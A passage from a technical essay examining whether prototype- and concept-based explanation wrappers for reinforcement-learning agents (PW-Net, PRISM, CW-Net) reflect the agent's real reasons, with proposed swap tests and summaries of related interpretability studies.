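He explains that the right move depends on the ball's motion, which the groups don't preserve. The original agents chose good moves from the same encoder output, so it must have contained that information. Suppose two screens differ by 0.3 in the one number that tracks the ball's direction, while typical screens differ by 10 because of which bricks remain. K-means will put the two together even if one requires moving left and the other moving right.

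According to *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), grouping states is safe when all the states in a group have nearly the same action values under the best policy. K-means cannot enforce this condition because it does not use actions, whereas PW-Net uses actions to learn its projections.

### One group or several similarities

Hard grouping also discards differences within a group. The toy PW-Net driver, with hairpins as prototypes, steered harder as the bends got sharper, but a PRISM-style driver would steer the same for every bend in a group. Suppose one group contained three equally common bends where the original steers at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. A PRISM-style driver trained on squared error would steer at the average, 0.53, in all three, which is too much for the gentle bend and too little for the hairpin. More groups would give finer steps but make the table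 longer.

In return, the second half of the decision is easier to check. An engineer could read all 64 rows and know every move the policy can recommend, whereas PW-Net can combine its scores in endless ways. But a position just inside a group gets the same explanation as one at its centre, so the group number does not show when a decision was close. PW-Net would show two similar scores in that case. In both systems, the step from the state to the group or the scores remains unreadable.

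| | ProtoX | PRISM | PW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Its own | The original agent's, frozen | The original agent's, frozen |
| Trained parts | Encoder, then linear layer, prototypes and output weights | Group centres and a new policy | Projection networks |
| What the action depends on | Weighted similarities to all prototypes | One group number | Weighted similarities to each action's prototypes |
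| Is the explanation part of the decision? | Only of ProtoX's prediction; the agent acts without it | Yes, for the new policy | Yes, for the wrapped agent |

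## Whether the similarity shown is the agent's real reason

When PW-Net matches the current view to a picture of a left-hand bend, a user will naturally conclude that the car is steering left because of the bend. For that conclusion to be right about the original agent, three things have to be true:

- The wrapped agent's action depends only on the similarity scores.
- States that are close in the projected space look similar to a person.
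- The original agent chose the action for the same reason as the wrapped one.

PW-Net's design guarantees only the first. The evidence on the second is discouraging, though it comes mostly from image classifiers. The third is doubtful even when the two agents act alike, because the original agent never compares anything with a prototype.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, built a benchmark for prototype explanations from a list of twelve desirable properties. They leave coherence, or whether an explanation fits what people already know, to user studies. They don't measure completeness, or how much of the decision process an explanation covers, because they consider that prototype networks satisfy it by design. For a wrapped agent, that guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because even when an action depends entirely on the similarity scores, those scores come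 from trained projections that nobody can read and can depend on almost anything.

### A score that restates the action

The worst case is a projection that simply copies the old final layer. Take a driver whose steering is a = w·z + b, and suppose that training gives the "left turn" projection the same weights, so that h(z) = w·z. Let z* be the encoded prototype state and a* the original agent's steering in that state. Then

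h(z) − h(z*) = w·z − w·z* = a − a*

sim = log(((a − a*)² + 1) / ((a − a*)² + ε))

The formula no longer includes the road, so the score depends only on how close the original agent's steering is to its steering in the prototype state. The same is true of a projection with 50 outputs if one encodes the steering and the other 49 are constant.

Suppose the original agent steers at −0.9 in two recorded frames, one showing a left-hand bend and the other showing the car correcting a slide on a straight road. If the agent steers at −0.8 now, the squared difference is 0.01 and the score is 4.61 (with ε = 0.0001), whichever frame is the prototype. A designer could swap the two pictures and the car would drive the same way, but the user would get a different explanation. "Similar to the left-turn prototype" would mean only that the agent is steering about as far left as it did in that picture.

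A multi-layer projection can go further. To produce a score of t, it has to put the current state at a squared distance of

d² = (1 − ε eᵗ) / (eᵗ − 1)

and a flexible enough network can learn to do that for nearly every state. The exception is the prototype state itself, where the distance is always zero. A picture of a right-hand bend could therefore serve as the "left turn" prototype, at the cost of steering the wrong way in that one frame and others very close to it.

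Imitation training doesn't discourage or force such solutions, because many projections fit the recording about equally well and some may respond to the bend itself. The derivation shows that restatement is possible, but how often it happens has to be measured.

The original agent's last layer uses z only through w·z, so it steers identically in any two states with the same w·z. A projection that restates the action is therefore an accurate copy of the agent's last step. Improving the projections so that the score separates the bend from the slide would make the score depend on a difference in z that had no effect on the original steering. The bend affected the steering only through the encoder, which a wrapper does not explain.

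### What the returns can and can't settle

If the objection is right, many choices of prototype should work equally well, and many do. In Car Racing, the return is about 220 whether people pick the prototypes, a search finds them or the head learns them. The similarity shown could still be the agent's real reason, since each set may contain a clear left-hand bend that the head can use. Humanoid Standup is harder to explain that way, because PW-Net apparently matched the original agent there using average states that may not resemble anything the robot does.

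The k-means wrapper's poor score of −1.56 probably doesn't count against the objection. Vamshi and Yang took this wrapper's prototypes from cluster centres within each action class, so every prototype came from states with roughly the right action. If any such state would do, the wrapper should have driven well, but only if its head could restate the action. That requires a trained projection, which the k-means wrapper probably lacks. Shared-PW-Net, which starts from k-means and adds a trained projection, drives as well as the original agent.

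The jointly trained PW-Net* is no better as a test. At least one version replaces its prototypes after training, which could ruin the agent's driving regardless of what the pictures show.

### Swapping the pictures

A direct test would be cheap, because training a head takes only about ten passes over the recording. It could go like this:

1. Train PW-Net as usual.
2. For each prototype, find a recorded state in which the original agent chose nearly the same action but the scene looks different, such as the slide on a straight road.
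3. Swap it in without retraining, and compare the scores on frames that the training didn't use.
4. Train new heads with the swapped states, with random recorded states, and with the original pictures exchanged between actions. Measure action agreement as well as return.

If the scores barely change in step 3, they only reflect the action, whereas a large change means they carry information about the scene. The replacement scene has to look different, because swapping one left-hand bend for another would leave the scores unchanged whichever explanation is true.

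Step 4 shows how much the choice of pictures constrains the head. If a head with a right-hand bend in the "left turn" slot still agrees with the original agent on nearly all frames, the picture has little to do with how the head works. A head with linear projections should stop agreeing, since its scores always peak at the prototype, but one with multi-layer projections might still agree.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a wrapped reinforcement-learning agent. The closest experiment is on object recognition. Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, kept a large image encoder frozen and trained a small head to match each photograph to one of several fixed prototypes. Each prototype is a list of 45 numbers, taken from a scan, that describe an object's three-dimensional shape. They then retrained the head with random prototypes, or with each object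 given another object's prototype.

| Objects | Correct prototypes | Random prototypes | Exchanged prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 industrial parts (T-LESS) | 56.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| 28 household objects (HOPE) | 45.9% | 42.9% | 43.1% |
| 18 gears, nuts and screws | 90.4% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Only the loss of about three points on household objects is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it did not recur with a second encoder. The head learned to map each photograph to whichever prototype its object had been given. When Tao and colleagues instead exchanged prototypes that the system compares with the photographs without a trained head in between, accuracy on the industrial parts fell from 56.0% to 1.3%. So the trained head makes the prototypes interchangeable, and PW-Net's projections also sit between the input and the prototypes.

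PW-Net sends the prototype state through the same projection as the current state, so a badly chosen picture always causes an error at that state. The shape prototypes have no such constraint, which is an important difference. The result makes restatement in PW-Net more plausible, but it can't replace the test.

Prototypes can matter more when the whole network is trained. Tao and colleagues also trained an image classifier from scratch, with 100 fixed prototypes arranged according to the meanings of the classes. It reached 57.1% accuracy, but only 50.0% when they exchanged the prototypes between classes. Exchanging them lowered accuracy in all 25 comparisons. This network had to fit 100 classes into ten dimensions, so it presumably mattered which classes were neighbours. A wrapper with four prototypes in a much larger space is less constrained by lack of room.

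### Pictures that mislead

In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025), García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu got a similar result with handwritten digits. Frozen random prototypes gave accuracy comparable to prototypes copied from a trained network, and a decoder still turned the random prototypes into sharp pictures of digits.

García-Cuesta and colleagues then trained a network to tell zeros from other digits. It was right 99.83% of the time, but one of its four prototypes looked like a perfect zero while its output weights favoured "other" by 66% to 34%. The twelve test images closest to that prototype were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed it. A user who saw only the picture would have mistaken this prototype for evidence of a zero. PW-Net's hand-set weights rule out this mismatch, but it could occur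 in Shared-PW-Net, which learns its output weights. One of the journal's referees objected that they had used a dataset too simple to support broad conclusions and had not released their code.

Different sets of prototypes can also give equal accuracy in classifying photographs. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) starts from a ProtoPNet with 21 prototypes, generates 25 more and deletes 19 unwanted ones, including nine new ones that mostly showed background. The edited network had exactly the same test accuracy as the original but used a different set of pictures to explain its predictions.

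In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) deliberately altered three bird classifiers that compare parts of images with prototypes. They replaced every prototype with the part of a car photograph that the network encoded most similarly, then adjusted the last layer. Two of the classifiers lost no more than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, ending at 83.6% and 85.7%, while the smallest fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. One of the classifiers now identified a seabird mainly by the resemblance between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

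These car parts were chosen to lie close to the old prototypes, so the calculation changed little. The experiment shows that two pictures can be near each other in the network's space without sharing anything that matters for recognising birds, but it doesn't show that a prototype's position is unimportant.

Baniecki and Biecek also retrained a skin-lesion classifier so that a small patch in the corner of an image would reverse its diagnosis, while penalising any change in the prototypes it displayed. In the most successful case, the patch changed 91% of diagnoses, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 87.5%. Doing this requires full control of the training, so it is unlikely to happen to a wrapper by accident, but it shows that a prototype display can look normal while something else determines the outcome.

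### What the network finds similar and what people do

A projection that responds to the scene could still measure a kind of similarity that people don't recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with ProtoPNet. They added invisible noise to photographs of birds to make a head prototype, for example, match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tried the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified images and counted a success if the best match for any of the five moved. This worked for 99.5% of images with one encoder and 93.0% with another.

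Training on deliberately perturbed images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy also fell by about 20 percentage points.

Such noise doesn't arise by chance, so their second experiment is more relevant to everyday use. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs, a difference people hardly notice. The networks were right about 81% of the time on test images compressed the same way, but only 45–50% on the uncompressed originals. They had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, yet the explanations still showed matching heads and wings. Compressing random training images from all species largely removed the problem.

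A game can contain similar clues. The bottom strip of the *Car Racing* image shows indicators such as the car's speed and steering-wheel position. If nobody crops that strip out, a projection could base its "left turn" score on the steering indicator, and the user would still see two pictures of a bend.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering four kinds of image explanation. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06).

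Their evidence does not clearly support their conclusion that ProtoPNet, too, differs from human judgement. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value apparently indicates agreement. Neither is statistically significant, but the p-values (0.49 and 0.12) match a test with only ten data points, presumably one for each prototype. A test that small would usually miss a moderate correlation, which −0.52 could well be.

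Participants also saw the matched image parts and judged whether ProtoPNet's predictions were right. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. When asked to pick the correct prediction out of four, they did so 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations contained some useful information, but they also made many errors look convincing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design because participants didn't see the similarity scores, which are part of the network's reasoning, and because people rate vague qualities inconsistently on a fine scale. Both criticisms are reasonable. Showing the scores might have helped participants reject wrong predictions, but it wouldn't have made the scores match the similarity people see any better. Inconsistent ratings could, however, hide some agreement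 between the scores and people's judgments.

Accuracy can't show whether the displayed similarity is the agent's real reason. In *OPAL* (2026), removing two parts of a prototype network left its accuracy intact but made its prototypes much less consistent and stable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses a more direct test, which slightly changes an image's brightness, colour and sharpness and records how far each prototype moves in the ranking of similarity scores. A researcher could do the same with a wrapped driving agent. If the "left turn" prototype drops from first place to third when the image gets a little brighter, but the steering hardly changes, the displayed match isn't a dependable reason for the steering.

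Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, give an example with a larger change. After they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of ProtoPNet's three best matches came from other species.

### From the wrapped agent to the original

Even if a wrapper passes all these tests, its new head could still choose the same actions as the original agent for different reasons. For example, suppose one number in z represents how sharp the bend is and another how slowly the car is going, and the two always rise together in the recording because the agent slows down for sharp bends. The original head might steer by the first number and the new head by the second. They would agree on every recorded frame, but the explanation would be wrong about the original agent every time. The difference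 would show only when the car entered a sharp bend at high speed.

This is easier to check than it was for ProtoX, because the wrapper shares the agent's encoder and ProtoX has its own. Moving z by a small step v changes the original agent's raw steering output by exactly w·v. A researcher can apply the same step in the wrapped agent, convert both outputs to steering commands, and check whether the two commands change by the same amount. If they do for many steps in many states, including steps away from the recorded states, the two heads respond to the same features. High action agreement on recorded states shows only that the heads match along the directions in which those states vary. Published evaluations of wrappers seem to measure only returns and action agreement.

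A designer can also avoid the problem by deploying the wrapped agent in place of the original. The explanation then has to be true of the wrapped agent alone, and any difference from the original matters only for performance. This doesn't help someone investigating why the original agent crashed.

### Concepts can carry hidden information

CW-Net's concepts are harder to turn into a restatement of the action, because labels tie each reading to something on the road. Baniecki and Biecek consider concept networks safer than prototype networks because an attacker can't simply exchange the concepts, and a person can compare each reading with the image.

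A reading is a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry information that isn't in the label, which is known as leakage. Suppose the road narrows ahead and no concept in the list covers this. The classifier could set "close to cyclist" to 0.15 for the trajectory that keeps its speed and 0.05 for the one that slows down, with no cyclist in sight. For a label of 0, the concept loss is 0.16 for the first reading and 0.05 for the second, so deviating from the label adds little to the loss. If the scoring layer multiplies this concept by −30, the faster trajectory scores −4.5 and the slower one −1.5. The car slows for the narrow road, but the safety driver sees a low cyclist reading that seems unrelated.

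Rounding every reading to 0 or 1 would stop most of this leakage, but it would also badly impair the planner. CW-Net has to rank around 100 trajectories using a short list of concepts, so many trajectories would tie. Some of the detail lost would also be legitimate, since trajectories differ in how close they bring the car to a stopped vehicle. A better approach is to test for leakage by comparing scenes that differ only in something not on the list, such as the width of the road. If the readings and the chosen trajectory both change, information is leaking.

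MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a 2026 MIT method that takes its concepts from the model itself. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal numbers into a small set of active features, first extracts the features. A language model that can also process images then describes each feature in plain words and marks which training images contain it. The researchers train a concept layer on those marks and insert it into the original model, which is then limited to five concepts per prediction. On bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other concept networks but less accurate than unrestricted networks.

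This should prevent failures like the one with CW-Net's cyclist concept, where people chose a concept that the encoder didn't represent. But it might also have hidden the underlying fault, because a list of concepts drawn from that planner would probably have left out cyclists, and a safety driver would have had to notice the omission. Because people had chosen the concept, a driver could see that it read near zero next to a real cyclist.

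The limit of five concepts reduces how much hidden information can get through, but each of the five values can still carry some. Antonio De Santis, the lead author, warns that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". The team leaves this leakage as a problem for future work and suggests adding more concept layers to block it.

### Two replies

In the user studies, people were better at judging the agent when they had prototypes or concepts. This is a good reason to show them, but it doesn't answer the restatement objection. People can learn what the car is doing even from a score that merely repeats "steer left", and they can spot an abnormal scene from the pictures alone. Kim and colleagues' participants couldn't rely on such cues, because they weren't bird experts and a misclassified bird looks as ordinary as any other. They believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong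 predictions.

The other reply is that an explanation can be useful because it looks wrong. If no prototype matches, the situation may be unfamiliar to the agent. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) applies this idea to an image classifier, which is supposed to abstain when it finds no relevant prototype. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behavior. Their versions, trained on skin lesions or X-rays, accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

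If the score only restated the action, a missing match would be even less reliable as a warning, because the score would be low when the agent does something unusual rather than when the scene is unusual. Suppose the agent fails to respond to an obstacle on the road and sets the gas at 0.90. If it set the gas at 0.95 in the "accelerate" prototype, the score is 5.95, a very strong match, so the user gets no warning that the agent has overlooked the obstacle.

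A wrong match is more promising. When CW-Net displayed a stopped vehicle on an empty track, the safety driver learned something that the braking alone didn't reveal, because a car can brake for many reasons and the concepts distinguish between some of them. A prototype can do the same only if its score depends on more than the action. If the "left turn" prototype matches on a straight road just because the car is steering left, the driver learns no more from the match than from watching the steering wheel.
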